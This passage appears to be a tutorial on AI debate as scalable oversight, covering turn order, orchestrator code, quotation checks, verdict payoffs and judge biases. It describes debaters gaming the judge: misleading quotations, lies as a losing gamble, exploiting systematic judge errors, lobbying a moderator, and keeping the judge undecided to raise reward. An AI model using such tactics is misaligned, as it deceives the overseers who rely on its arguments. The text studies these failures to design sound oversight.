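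The debate can be run twice, with Alice speaking first in one and second in the other, and one judge deciding who did better overall. The debaters can still reply to each other in turn, but the judge has twice as much to read. Using a different judge for each debate avoids the extra reading, but then nobody compares the performances directly, and the developer needs a rule for combining verdicts that may conflict.

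**A points handicap.** In Go, the player who moves second receives 6.5 extra points to compensate. A developer could handicap the first speaker in a debate similarly, for instance by requiring the judge to be more than 60% sure before deciding for that speaker. This gives the judge nothing more to read, but it requires graded scores, and Irving and colleagues say it is unclear how to ask for them. They add that ordinary win-or-lose verdicts can serve as scores if they are noisy enough, because the share of debates a debater wins is then a graded measure. If the first speaker almost always won, the verdicts would contain too little information about the arguments for any handicap to help.

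The handicap also has to match the judge. The developer must set its size, and even its direction, from measurements on debates with known right answers, and it may not stay correct as the debaters learn.

### The order of writing and the order of reading

Speaking order determines what each debater knows when writing and which statement the judge reads first. A simultaneous debate equalises what the debaters know, but the judge still has to read one statement first. In the debates of Kenton and colleagues, that was always Alice's, whether or not Bob had seen it before writing his own.

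The easiest way to deal with reading order is to take a finished transcript, swap the two debaters' statements within each round, and ask the judge for another verdict. Khan and colleagues did this, according to Kenton and colleagues, who learned it from them. The swap suited Khan and colleagues' debates because they were simultaneous, so no statement replied to another in the same round. In a sequential debate, the swap would put Bob's reply before the statement it answers. Bob would also keep the advantage of having read Alice's statement before writing his own.

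To correct for the order of writing, the debaters must debate again with their places swapped. Kenton and colleagues generated new debates when they tested both orders. But a model rarely writes the same thing twice, so if the two verdicts differ, the cause may be the order or a better argument in the new debate. Telling these apart requires many debates in each order.

### What happened when researchers varied the order

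Kenton and colleagues, whose judges were all models, found no significant difference in judges' accuracy between sequential and simultaneous debates, and concluded that Bob's potential advantage was unimportant. Running questions in both orders instead of one did not significantly change average accuracy either.

Average accuracy is a poor way to detect an order effect, though. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time when the correct side speaks first and 70% when it speaks second. If the correct side speaks first in half of the debates, the average is 80%, the same as for a judge who is right 80% of the time in either order. Sequential debate could therefore have favoured Bob in this study without changing the result that Kenton and colleagues report.

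The researchers also checked for position bias by recording how often each judge chose the first answer and the second. Judges often preferred one position, and the preference was stronger after a debate than in direct judging or consultancy. Using both orders did not remove it. Since Alice always defended the first answer and spoke first, the preference could come from the order of the answers or of the statements. That it was stronger after debates suggests that the statements contributed.

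Kenton and colleagues conclude that assigning the positions at random is enough. This is reasonable advice for an experiment, where only the average matters. It does not help someone who has to rely on a single verdict, because the advantage is just as large when the debater who gets it is chosen at random.

Carro and colleagues (2025) found that model judges favoured whoever spoke second. The largest effect in people favoured whoever spoke first. Liu and colleagues had 369 people each read one debate of six turns, with the same side speaking first at every stage. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical device designed to sway the judge. People identified the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. In the debates without rhetorical devices, the figures were 75% and 32%, but only 72 people read those debates.

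People chose the first speaker 63% of the time when that speaker was right and 59% when that speaker was wrong. Speaking first seems to have mattered much more than whether the accusation was true. The side with the rhetorical device also did better when it spoke first, winning 67% of the time compared with 50% when it spoke second.

However, the experiment used only four stories, and Liu and colleagues never reversed the speaking order within a story. The side accusing the culprit always spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. The table gives the results for each story. The figures for people cover only those who explained their verdict in writing, and the figures for models come from six model judges who read the versions without rhetorical devices.

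| Story | Side accusing the culprit speaks | People who were right | Model judges who were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | first | 72% | 3 of 6 |
| *The Diamond Necklace* | first | 66% | 2 of 6 |
| *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* | second | 51% | 5 of 6 |
| *The Missing Briefcase* | second | 29% | 3 of 6 |

People's accuracy differed by 22 points between the last two stories, although both had the same speaking order. That difference is as large as the supposed order effect. The culprit may have been easier to identify in the first two stories. Even if speaking order made no difference, there would be a one in six chance that the two easiest stories were the ones in which the correct side spoke first.

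Liu and colleagues argue that they avoided this problem by balancing the speaking order across the stories, and they report that the difference is statistically significant (p < 0.001). But that calculation treats the 369 people as independent observations, when the relevant observations are the four stories. Showing each story in both orders would have separated the effect of the order from that of the story.

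In the four debates without rhetorical devices, the model judges chose the second speaker in 15 of 24 verdicts, while about 71% of the people who read them chose the first. The models were right in five of 12 verdicts when the correct side spoke first and in eight of 12 when it spoke second, the reverse of the pattern in people. So the stories in which the correct side spoke first were not easier for every judge. This is only weak evidence that speaking order affected people's choices, because there were very few model verdicts, and models and people may find different clues difficult.

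The debaters in Liu and colleagues' study never saw each other's actual words, which also limits what the result can mean. In the rebuttals, each replied to a fixed outline of the opponent's case, and in the earlier arguments they had instructions not to reply at all. The second speaker therefore lacked the extra information that makes going second attractive in a sequential debate, so any order effect must come mainly from the order in which the judge read the arguments.

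These results conflict less than they appear to, because Kenton and colleagues measured average accuracy, which can stay the same even if judges favour the first or last speaker. People may favour the speaker they read first and models the one they read last, as they tended to on the same four debates. If this pattern holds up, a handicap tuned on human judges would make model judges worse. Training a model to imitate human verdicts could also add a bias of its own. The evidence is still too thin to settle the direction for either kind of judge, so anyone running debates should measure the bias of the judge they use.

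### Order in group discussions

Studies of multi-agent debate have examined turn order more directly. They are indirect evidence here because their models can change their minds and the discussion is not meant to help a weaker judge.

Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, put one strong model in a group with two copies of a weaker one. The three spoke in turn for four rounds, each reading everything said so far, and the majority answer became the group's answer. On some questions, the strong and weak models had given different answers when working alone, and the group adopted one of the two. In those cases, the group chose the strong model's answer 79.8% of the time when that model spoke first and 58.8% when it spoke last. The group's overall accuracy fell by much less, from 68.8% to 66.4%.

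The likely reason is that models tend to agree with what they have just read. When the strong model spoke last, it had already read two weaker models' answers. Instructing it to be less agreeable raised its share by about ten points. Debaters who must defend assigned answers cannot switch to their opponent's, so the effect may not occur in a debate before a judge.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, found an advantage for the last place instead. The models each answered alone, then read a list of the others' answers and revised their own simultaneously. Putting the correct answers at the end of the list improved accuracy by 22.8% for the small model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, but by only 3% to 4% for GPT-4o-mini. Nobody can use this ordering directly on an open question, because it requires knowing which answers are correct.

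The two findings are compatible because Xu and colleagues changed which models had to write after reading the others, which altered the content of the discussion, while Zhang and colleagues mainly changed where existing answers appeared in the text. A model may influence the others most by speaking first, but a model that reads all the answers together is influenced most by those nearest the end. A model judge reads a finished transcript in this way, which fits the slight preference for second speakers among the model judges of Liu and colleagues.

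Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash assign blame in 1,000 everyday disputes from Reddit. When two models gave their first verdicts at the same time, GPT-4.1 later revised its verdict in only 0.6% to 3.1% of the disputes, while the other two models revised theirs in 28% to 41%. But when the models spoke in turn, GPT-4.1 was one of the two that conformed most to earlier speakers, and the order strongly affected its verdicts. Apparently it resisted changing its verdict only after it had committed to one. A judge who records an opinion before reading a debate might also become less likely to change it, although these experiments did not test that.

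Not every comparison finds a difference. In *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality*, Zargari Marandi (2026) had three models discuss the effect of 20 events on inflation. Some groups could see only statements from the current round, and others only those from the round before. The two arrangements did not differ significantly in how often the models referred to one another, how varied their arguments were or how far their forecasts converged. The study was small and did not measure whether the answers were correct.

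### Keeping only the verdicts that agree

A developer can run each debate in both orders and discard the cases in which the verdicts conflict. A debater then has to win both when speaking first and when speaking second, so neither position gives an advantage. If the figures from Liu and colleagues reflected a real order effect, they would show how much this helps.

Suppose one judge reads the debate with the correct side speaking first and is right 63% of the time. Another judge reads the debate with the correct side speaking second and is right 41% of the time. If their verdicts are independent, the probability of each combination of verdicts is the product of the individual probabilities.

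| Correct side speaks first | Correct side speaks second | Share of cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 0.63 × 0.41 = 26% | keep, correct |
| wrong | wrong | 0.37 × 0.59 = 22% | keep, incorrect |
| right | wrong | 0.63 × 0.59 = 37% | discard, first speaker won both |
| wrong | right | 0.37 × 0.41 = 15% | discard, second speaker won both |

The verdicts agree in about 48% of cases, and about 54% of the agreed verdicts are correct. A single debate in a random order would give a verdict every time and be right 52% of the time. The developer runs twice as many debates and discards more than half of the cases to gain about two percentage points of accuracy. Deciding the discarded cases by coin toss would bring the overall accuracy back to 52%.

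Keeping only the verdicts that agree across both orders removes the bias from turn order, but the judges had very little ability to tell who was right. The odds of a correct verdict are 0.63/0.37, or 1.70, in one order and 0.41/0.59, or 0.69, in the other. Among agreed verdicts, the odds are the product of the two, about 1.18. Any advantage that multiplies the odds in one order and divides them by the same amount in the other cancels out of this product, which leaves only the effect of the judges' ability.

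Assuming independence is optimistic, because two judges may find the same questions easy and the same lies convincing. They would then agree more often, but their agreement would be weaker evidence that they are right. If their verdicts overlapped as much as these accuracies allow, they would agree in 78% of cases and be right in about 53% of those.

The procedure works much better for judges who can already tell good arguments from bad. For example, a judge might be right 90% of the time in one order and 70% in the other, a gap nearly as large as in the study. If the two verdicts were independent, they would agree in 66% of cases and be right in about 95% of those, compared with 80% for a single debate in a random order.

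## Enforcing the rules in software

In a debate between models, a program called the orchestrator runs the debate and enforces the speaking order. Developers can put a rule in the debaters' instructions and hope that the models obey it, or they can have the orchestrator reject any statement that breaks it. The orchestrator can enforce rules that don't require it to understand the argument, such as rules about whose turn it is or how many words a statement can contain, but it cannot check this way whether a statement is true.

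### The orchestrator's state and loop

The orchestrator's state, which the debaters cannot change, includes the phase (debating, judging or abandoned), the current speaker, the turn number, the limits and the record of accepted statements. *Debate* (2026), an entry in an online catalogue of software design patterns, recommends that models write the arguments while code controls the order and the stopping rule. Otherwise a model may declare agreement just because the conversation sounds settled.

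The following pseudocode runs a sequential debate of three rounds.

```
schedule = [Alice, Bob, Alice, Bob, Alice, Bob]
record   = []
phase    = "debating"
turn     = 1

while phase is "debating" and turn <= 6:
    speaker  = schedule[turn]
    view     = permitted_view(speaker, record)
    accepted = false

    repeat up to 2 times, until accepted:
        reply    = request_statement(speaker, view, timeout = 60 seconds)
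        accepted = check(reply, speaker, max_words = 150)

    if accepted:
        append(record, turn, speaker, public_part(reply))
        turn = turn + 1
    else:
        phase = "abandoned"

if phase is "debating":
    phase   = "judging"
    verdict = ask_judge(question, answers, record)
```

The permitted view contains the rules, the question, both answers and the record so far, plus the source text in the hidden-text setting. In a simultaneous debate, the program would collect both statements of a round before adding either to the record.

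A language model writes only when a program calls it, so Bob cannot interrupt Alice in this loop. He can still break the order by writing her next statement in his own reply, because a model that receives a transcript may continue it. Michael and colleagues told their AI debaters that they would be disqualified for writing lines for the opponent or the judge. An orchestrator can reject any reply that has a line starting with the opponent's name.

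### Rules that code can enforce

When debaters run as separate programs that can submit text at any time, the software has to check whose turn it is. The developer zolcal's small open-source tool *debate* does this for two AI agents that review each other's code. An agent posts by running a command, which rejects the post if it is the other agent's turn. The tool has no judge, and its documentation distinguishes it from the debate game described here, but the same check would work in that game.

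Software can easily measure the length of an argument, but models often miss a target length. Khan and colleagues asked for 100 words and accepted between 70 and 150, after finding that Claude sometimes wrote 70 words more than requested. For every argument it needed, their program generated three candidates and discarded the invalid ones. If too few remained, it used invalid candidates and cut off any text over the limit. The limit mattered because their model judges favoured longer arguments, even when they were worse. Cutting guarantees a statement of the right length but may remove its conclusion. Asking the debater again requires another call but lets it choose what to leave out.

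A counter is enough to enforce the number of turns. But code can also enforce a badly chosen stopping rule. In the sample program in *Debate*, the participants vote as they speak, and the discussion stops once one option has enough votes. The program counts every vote in the transcript, so two participants can reach a threshold of three by voting the same way in two successive phases. In the sample run, where the threshold is two, the discussion ends after the opening proposals, before anyone has criticised them. A reader can find these faults in the code, which would be much harder if a model decided when to stop.

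The orchestrator has to separate a debater's reasoning from its argument to keep the reasoning private. Khan and colleagues had debaters put the two between different markers, and their orchestrator copied only the argument into the transcript. It treated a reply without the argument marker as invalid. Rejecting such a reply is safer than publishing all of it, because it might include the debater's admission that its assigned answer is wrong.

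Response times can also reveal which debater is dishonest. Michael and colleagues noticed that the dishonest debater often took longer, so their software withheld both statements from the judge until both debaters had submitted them. An orchestrator that shows the judge when each statement arrived would undo this precaution.

The record should be append-only. In zolcal's tool, each entry has a number, and an agent corrects a mistake by adding a new entry instead of editing the old one. The posting command only adds entries, but an agent with permission to edit files could change the record directly. Keeping the record in a version-control system makes such a change visible. It is safer to give only the orchestrator write access and to store a copy where the debaters cannot reach it.

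### Rules that models may ignore

Michael and colleagues instructed GPT-4 not to repeat a quotation it had already used, but 35% of the text it quoted in debates was repeated, compared with 3% for human debaters. A program could have caught the repetition by comparing each quotation with the record.

Khan and colleagues moved one rule from the instructions into code. In some of their debates, another model criticised a debater's draft before the debater revised it. The researchers told debaters not to mention the critique, but some still did, more often when defending the wrong answer. The judge could have used these mentions to guess which debater was wrong, so the researchers made the program reject any argument that contained the word "critique".

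A ban on conceding is harder to enforce. In one study, debaters sometimes admitted that their assigned answer was wrong despite explicit instructions not to, and far more often when it really was wrong. A concession can take many forms, so a search for particular words will miss some. Concessions also make the judge's task trivial and inflate the measured accuracy.

Zolcal's documentation draws the same distinction between what the tool enforces and what it only requests. In one incident, an unattended agent posted in the proper order but made an outdated claim about the state of the code because it relied on earlier messages instead of checking. The documentation says the protocol can force when an agent speaks, but "it cannot force what the agent says to be correct".

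### Checking quotations

In the hidden-text setting, software can verify claims that certain words appear in the source. When Khan and colleagues removed quotations and left only arguments, model judges became less accurate because debaters defending the wrong answer could lie more easily.

Their check works as follows:

1. The debater puts a marker at each end of a quotation.
2. The program converts the quotation and the story to lower case and removes the punctuation.
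3. It searches the story for exactly that sequence of characters.
4. It labels the quotation "verified" if it finds a match and "unverified" if it does not.

The program checks only text inside quotation markers, so a debater can still invent a line and present it as ordinary text. It also labels quotations it cannot verify instead of rejecting them, so the judge has to act on the label. The model judges initially believed unverified quotations as readily as verified ones, until the researchers gave them more explicit instructions.

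Khan and colleagues tested the new instructions on 150 questions by changing the labels in finished transcripts. The judges' accuracy was high when the wrong side's quotations were marked as unverified, and low when the correct side's were. The judges followed the labels even when they were misleading, so an honest debater could lose credibility by harmlessly miscopying one word. Rejecting the statement and asking for a corrected quotation would avoid this.

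The interface built by Michael and colleagues showed verified quotations in yellow. A side panel listed them in story order, which helped the judge see how they fitted together. Each turn could contain up to 750 characters, including at most 250 of quotation. AI debaters were also warned of "immediate disqualification" for misquoting, but a warning like this is only a request unless the program disqualifies debaters who misquote.

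An exact match shows that the words are in the source, but not that they mean what the debater claims. If a story contains the sentence "Nobody believed that the captain sold the ship," the quotation "the captain sold the ship" would pass the check. A longer quotation can also mislead if the debater leaves out what happens later.

This happened in a debate about why Pashkov, a Russian spy in the story *The Cool War*, sells weapons to Cuban agents. The correct answer was that he wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats, and the wrong answer was that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. The debater defending the wrong answer quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The quotation was real and seemed decisive. After the opening statements, the judge gave the correct answer a probability of only 30%.

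The other debater then quoted a later passage in which Pashkov, who has taken an invoice from the Cubans, leaves it in a stolen car, where it will incriminate them. The judge ended the debate 99% confident in the correct answer. When a human consultant defended the wrong answer to the same question without an opponent, the judge got it wrong.

The limit on quotations also affected this debate. The judge twice asked for the whole conversation between Pashkov and the Cubans, and the debater replied that it was too long to quote. A limit that stops debaters from pasting in the entire story can also give them an excuse to leave out context.

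Debate therefore relies on the opponent to find the passage that corrects a misleading quotation, and opponents often fail to. Khan and colleagues found that in 67% of the debates where human judges chose the wrong answer, the side arguing for the correct answer had chosen its quotations poorly.

### Refusals, timeouts and malformed replies

The invented log below is from a debate in which Alice and Bob run as separate programs. Each statement may have up to 150 words, and a debater has 60 seconds and two attempts per turn.

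| Time | Whose turn | What arrived | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Alice, turn 1 | 142 words from Alice | accepted as entry 1 |
| 10:00:09 | Bob, turn 2 | 38 words from Alice | refused, out of turn |
| 10:00:31 | Bob, turn 2 | 187 words from Bob | refused, too long; one attempt left |
| 10:00:52 | Bob, turn 2 | 149 words from Bob | accepted as entry 2 |
| 10:01:52 | Alice, turn 3 | nothing for 60 seconds | timeout; one attempt left |
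| 10:02:10 | Alice, turn 3 | reply with no marked argument | malformed; debate abandoned |

Alice's extra statement does not use up one of Bob's attempts or change whose turn it is. The software keeps refused texts in a log separate from the record that Bob and the judge read. Otherwise, a debater could get an additional argument across by having it refused.

Developers have to decide in advance what happens when a debater runs out of attempts. Zolcal's tool retries once after a delay and then alerts a human supervisor, which prevents two agents from running up costs in an endless loop. In a debate before a judge, the program could also skip the turn, declare the other side the winner or abandon the debate.

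If a timeout counts as a loss, a network fault can decide the debate, and the outcome is then not evidence about which answer is correct. Abandoning the debate avoids this problem, but it can distort the results if one side fails more often. For example, models trained to be honest may refuse to defend some false answers, so the remaining debates would over-represent the falsehoods they were willing to defend. Researchers can reveal such a bias by reporting how many debates they abandoned and which side failed in each.

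### A fixed schedule or a moderator

The orchestrator can ask another model to choose the next speaker instead of following a list. Motger and colleagues analysed 151 multi-agent debate designs in their survey and found a moderator or similar leader in 17.2% of them. Some moderators also steer the discussion or decide which contributions go forward. In a debate before a judge, a moderator that decides which contributions go forward could influence the verdict by withholding arguments.

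AutoGen, a widely used framework for building multi-agent systems, offers a fixed schedule called RoundRobinGroupChat, which chooses speakers without using a model. According to *Debate*, it stores the messages, the current turn and the next speaker's position in the list of participants, and selects one participant at a time.

A moderator can call on whoever is best placed to answer a point, but it may not follow the rules it is supposed to enforce. In *ARGSBASE*, Turkstra, Nabhani and Al-Khatib (2026) built a system in which a person discusses a topic with two models while a third moderates. The moderator struggled to apply all the turn-taking rules, so the developers moved some of them into code, including a ban on speaking twice in a row. The moderator now chooses the next speaker only when the coded rules don't determine one. With just two debaters, that ban alone would force them to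 alternate, and the moderator could choose only who speaks first.

A fixed schedule makes an experiment easier to repeat. The models may write different statements on a second run, but they will speak in the same order and the same number of times. If a moderator chooses who speaks, the order can also change, because it depends on the moderator's version and instructions, on chance and on what the debaters have just said. Motger and colleagues note that studies rarely control speaking order, and that comparisons between studies are unreliable when the studies don't report such choices. They propose turning their classification into a specification that a program could run.

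A fixed schedule is also easier to audit than a moderator, because the auditor only has to compare the names in the record with the list. To check a moderator, the auditor also needs its instructions and every choice it made. Even with a complete log, the auditor can confirm only that the program carried out those choices, and still has to judge whether they were fair. Opposed debaters might also learn to persuade the moderator to call on them more often.

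### The case for interruption

A disadvantage of strict turns is that debaters must wait for their turn to challenge a false premise. If Alice's opening sentence is wrong, she can build the rest of her statement on it before Bob can object.

In *Interruptible Multi-Agent Debate*, Kimura, Fukuda and colleagues (2026) tested an alternative with three copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The program revealed a statement one sentence at a time. After each sentence, the listeners could ask to interrupt and rate the urgency from 0 to 9. The program granted the most urgent request and discarded the rest of the interrupted statement.

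The researchers compared this system, on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, with two that revealed whole statements. All three started from the same mix of right and wrong answers, allowed 500 tokens (words or parts of words) of public discussion, and took the majority answer at the end.

| How the models took turns | Correct when two of three started wrong | Correct when one of three started wrong |
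|---|---|---|
| Fixed order, whole statements | 37.2% | 68.7% |
| Most urgent speaker next, whole statements | 43.7% | 73.8% |
| Most urgent speaker next, interruption allowed | 49.5% | 79.2% |

The gap of 10 to 12 points between fixed order and interruption overstates the benefit of interrupting. In the fixed order, the models with wrong answers always spoke first, which probably made fixed order look worse. The lower two rows use the same rule for choosing speakers and differ by 5 to 6 points. Some of that difference may have come from extra thinking, because the models privately reconsidered their answers after every turn, and one-sentence turns gave them more chances to do so.

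Interruptions could also spread errors. When two models had started with wrong answers, 15.2% of interruptions led a listener to switch from a wrong answer to the right one, and 7.1% led a listener to switch from the right answer to a wrong one. Interruptions by models with the right answer worked best early on. After 300 to 349 of the 500 tokens had been used, interruptions by models with the wrong answer were more likely to succeed.

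Like the other studies of group discussion, Kimura and colleagues' work is only indirect evidence about debate before a judge. A judge who reads only the finished transcript sees the false premise and the reply to it together. The premise still does some harm, because the honest debater has to use part of a limited turn to correct it.

Allowing interruptions would also give opposing debaters an incentive to claim maximum urgency and to cut each other off just before the decisive step of an explanation. The orchestrator could not judge whether an interruption was justified, because it cannot understand the argument.

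Fixed turns also make debates comparable. Both sides get the same number of statements and the same maximum length, so when researchers change the judge or the debaters, they know that any difference in the results did not come from one side taking more of the time. Developers who want faster correction can keep the fixed order and shorten the turns. With a limit of one or two sentences, Bob can challenge a false premise almost at once, and Alice still gets to finish her sentence. However, shorter turns require more calls to the models and break up the argument that the judge reads.

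## How the verdict is reached

When the debaters have finished, a judge decides between them. In training, the developer has to turn that decision into a reward for each debater. The form of the verdict, the size of the reward and the judge's instructions all affect what debaters learn to do.

### The moderator and the judge

The model called the judge may not be the one that decides the debate. In *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)*, Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi (2024) had models debate which of two chatbot replies was better. The Judge scores both sides on qualities such as relevance and accuracy, and in longer debates the debaters use its feedback in the next round. Other models, the jurors, then decide the verdict by majority vote.

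D3's Judge is therefore mainly a moderator, although its total score breaks ties. It may also influence the jurors' votes, because they read its scores and feedback along with the arguments.

In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), several models act as jurors, discussing and assessing another model's step-by-step reasoning. A moderator chooses the order in which the jurors speak. If the moderator fails, the program switches to a fixed rotation, and the same jurors still decide. If a juror keeps failing, the program removes it, which changes who decides and can leave an even number of votes.

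### A winner, a probability, a score or no decision

The simplest verdict is just the name of the winner, so a judge who is 51% sure gives the same verdict as one who is 99% sure. A probability shows how sure the judge is. Separate scores for each answer can also show that both are bad, which a probability divided between the two cannot. D3's jurors score each reply and write a reason for their scores.

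A judge may also decline to decide. Michael and colleagues let judges effectively abstain by giving each answer a probability of about 50%. They hoped that a confusing debate would leave judges unsure instead of confidently wrong. A developer can also discard verdicts below a chosen confidence level. When Carro and colleagues kept only the human verdicts with a stated confidence of at least 75 out of 100, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 74.0%. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy only to 75.0% and left just 27.6% of the verdicts.

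Asking for a probability is useful only if the judge has a reason to state it honestly. Michael and colleagues therefore gave each judge a score:

score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

Here *p* is the final probability the judge gave to the correct answer, and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue the debate. The highest possible score is 0. Suppose a judge believes there is a 70% chance that Alice is right. The table shows the judge's expected score for stating different probabilities, before any deduction for extra rounds.

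| Stated probability that Alice is right | Score if she is right | Score if she is wrong | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 70% | −0.51 | −1.74 | −0.88 |
| 90% | −0.15 | −3.32 | −1.10 |
| 99% | −0.01 | −6.64 | −2.00 |

A judge who is 70% sure of an answer can expect the best score by reporting 70%. Another round of debate lowers the score by 0.05, which is about what the judge would gain by becoming 74% sure instead.

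This score can show problems that accuracy does not. People judging debates between copies of GPT-4 were right 78% of the time but averaged −1.20, so they would have done better to say 50% at the start and stop. A judge who always said 78% and was right that often would average −0.76, and the penalty for extra rounds was less than 0.2. The rest of the loss must have come from judges stating probabilities that did not match how often they were right. Michael and colleagues found that judges in all their experiments were overconfident when they were at least 90% sure.

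### Turning a verdict into a payoff

In the simplest scheme, the winner gets everything. Irving and colleagues warned in 2018 that this tempts a losing debater to gamble, much as a Go player who is behind may start a large fight. The fight makes the player's expected final score worse but offers some chance of winning, and the size of a defeat doesn't matter. A losing debater's gamble might be harmless, such as looking for a subtle argument that might work, or it might be a lie.

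Suppose Bob is losing. If he makes his best honest argument, the judge will give his answer a 30% chance of being right. If he makes a misleading claim instead, there is a one in four chance that Alice will fail to expose it, in which case the judge will give his answer 60%. If she does expose it, the judge will give his answer 5%.

| How Bob is paid | Honest argument | Misleading claim (average) | Better for Bob |
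|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if the judge favours his answer, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.25 | misleading claim |
| A score from −1 to 1, where 50% counts as 0 | −0.40 | −0.63 | honest argument |
| log₂ of the probability given to his answer | −1.74 | −3.43 | honest argument |

The second row uses a remedy suggested by Irving and colleagues: the judge gives Alice any score from −1 to 1, and Bob receives its negative. The judge must provide more information than when naming a winner, and the remedy works only if the debaters usually expose misleading claims. If Bob's claim had a three in four chance of succeeding, making it would be his better choice under all three schemes.

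Michael and colleagues scored their debaters by the third scheme. Only the judge lost points for extra rounds, because otherwise a debater who expected to lose could save points by losing faster, perhaps by arguing badly. However, logarithmic scores are not zero-sum. The debaters' scores add up to −2 when the judge is at 50%, and to about −3.5 when the judge is 90% sure of either side. This probably matters little to people competing on a leaderboard, but a model that plays both sides in training could raise its total reward by keeping the judge undecided.

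When the judge is a model, a developer can get a graded payoff by asking for the verdict several times. Kenton and colleagues (2026) asked the judge for eight independent verdicts on each debate and gave each debater a payoff equal to its share of the votes. If six of the eight votes went to Alice, she received 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The payoffs add up to 1 instead of 0, which does not change the debaters' best strategies.

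Repeating the vote also makes the reward less random. If the judge chooses Alice three times out of four, her reward from a single vote has a standard deviation of 0.43, and averaging eight votes reduces this to 0.15. But the average measures only how consistently the judge favours Alice, so if the judge makes the same mistake every time, Alice can receive the full reward for a wrong answer.

The rules must also set a payoff for when the judge refuses to decide. If each debater then receives half, Bob would prefer a judge who is too confused to decide over one who gives his answer 30%. Debaters may also say they don't know the answer, if they can defend saying so. Irving and colleagues expect developers to notice if debaters do this so often that debate becomes useless, but think developers might not notice if debaters fail to admit ignorance when they should.

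### What the judge should reward

Irving and colleagues want judges to punish a misleading statement once the opponent has exposed it, even if the verdict then doesn't answer the original question. This rule makes sense if the debaters are so good that an honest one never needs to say anything false. Michael and colleagues used human debaters, who could misread a story, so they told judges to work out which answer the question's writer had marked as correct.

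Judges usually decided against a debater caught in an obvious lie anyway. This sometimes led them to the wrong answer, because the debater defending the correct one had made a mistake. In at least one debate, that debater lied on purpose, thinking it would help. In debates between people, exposed false statements by the side defending the correct answer contributed to 8% of the wrong verdicts. Michael and colleagues expect a harsher rule to become more useful as debaters improve.

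Their instruction works only when somebody has already marked an answer as correct. When users ask their own questions, the right answer to an ambiguous one may depend on what they need. Michael and colleagues warn that debaters might persuade a user to accept a misleading framing of the question, and so an answer that harms the user's interests.

Judges must also decide how to treat a point that goes unanswered. As in the holiday example, silence can be evidence that a claim is true. But Irving and colleagues also allow a debater to refute one of the opponent's points and ignore the rest, so a judge has to work out whether the debater could not answer a point or did not need to because the opponent's argument had already failed elsewhere. A more cautious judge could ignore silence and decide only when one side has proved its case. Michael and colleagues point out that this gives up some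 of the power of debate, since every claim then needs its own proof.

Researchers must also choose whether the judge rules on the answer or the reasoning behind it. The judge in Kenton and colleagues' 2026 study decided only whether the final answer to a mathematics problem was correct. Under this rule, a critic who finds a real error in the working should still lose if the answer is right. Researchers can easily check such verdicts against an answer key, but a model can earn a reward for unsound reasoning that reaches the right answer by chance. That is a bigger problem when the user needs the reasoning itself, such as an argument that a system is safe.

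The wording of the judges' instructions may affect the verdict. Irving and colleagues cite research in which people scored higher on science tests when they were told to answer from what is known instead of what they believe. Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges a checklist that covers the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments, to work through before they decide. They report that checklists have made different judges' decisions more alike, but nobody has yet shown that this checklist would help in debates between AI systems. Judges could also agree more often without becoming more accurate, because the same checklist could lead all of them to overlook the same thing.

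### Biases of model judges and how to correct them

Word limits counteract model judges' preference for longer arguments. Kenton and colleagues enforced their limits by reducing a debater's reward in proportion to how far a critique or rebuttal exceeded them. Limits of up to 150 words worked, but they could stop the critic from explaining a complicated error clearly.

The usual correction for position bias is to ask the judge for a verdict in each order and average the two. If a judge gives Alice an 80% chance when her statement comes first and 50% when it comes second, the average is 65%. Averaging removes the bias only if the bias raises the probability in one order as much as it lowers it in the other. A developer can also record how often the judge chooses the same side in both orders. In D3, a single juror did so 81.7% of the time, and a panel of five did so 90.1% of the time. These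 figures don't measure accuracy, because a judge can make the same mistake in both orders.

Models may also favour text written by models from their own family. Harrasse and colleagues measure this by counting how often a judge prefers a reply from its own family when people preferred the other reply. They remove source names from the arguments before the jurors read them, but a model might still recognise a familiar style. This bias matters less when both debaters are copies of the same model, since the judge then has no reason to favour either one's style.

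Overconfidence is harder to correct, because a model's stated confidence may be a poor guide to whether it is right. Carro and colleagues assigned some model judges a true belief before the debate and others a false one. Judges outvoted by their panel after the debate reported an average confidence of 81.5 out of 100 if their assigned belief was true and 78.7 if it was false. Telling the judges to hold a belief may have inflated both figures. A developer can test the judge on debates with known answers and adjust its stated confidence to match its accuracy, but the adjustment may not hold on harder questions.

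### When debaters look for the judge's mistakes

Averaging reduces random errors, but debaters can exploit systematic ones. *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, considers a judge who is wrong on only a small share of ordinary questions. Even if that share is 1%, debaters who learn where the errors lie could steer most debates towards them. The judge's accuracy on ordinary questions would then be a poor guide to their accuracy after a debate.

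The post proposes a rule for debates in which Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob argues that it is false. Bob may overwrite the judge's answers to a small share of the possible questions, such as the 1% on which the judge could be wrong. With ideal debaters, Alice can win only if her argument still holds when Bob changes those answers. To stop Bob from overwriting too many answers, the developer saves a copy of him before the debate and asks it which questions in a random sample it would reject.

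Letting Bob overwrite a share of the judge's answers protects against errors when nobody knows which answers are wrong, but someone still has to decide how large the share should be and which questions to count. One reader objected that all the questions relevant to a debate might fit within Bob's 1%. Bob could then overwrite every answer Alice needs, even if the judge would have answered all of them correctly.

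### When several judges are better than one

A panel can help if its members make different mistakes. Suppose three judges are each right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right in 0.6³ = 21.6% of debates, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 43.2%, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. If each judge is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right 42.5% of the time.

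| Each judge is right | Majority of three | Majority of seven |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64.8% | 71.0% |
| 45% | 42.5% | 39.2% |

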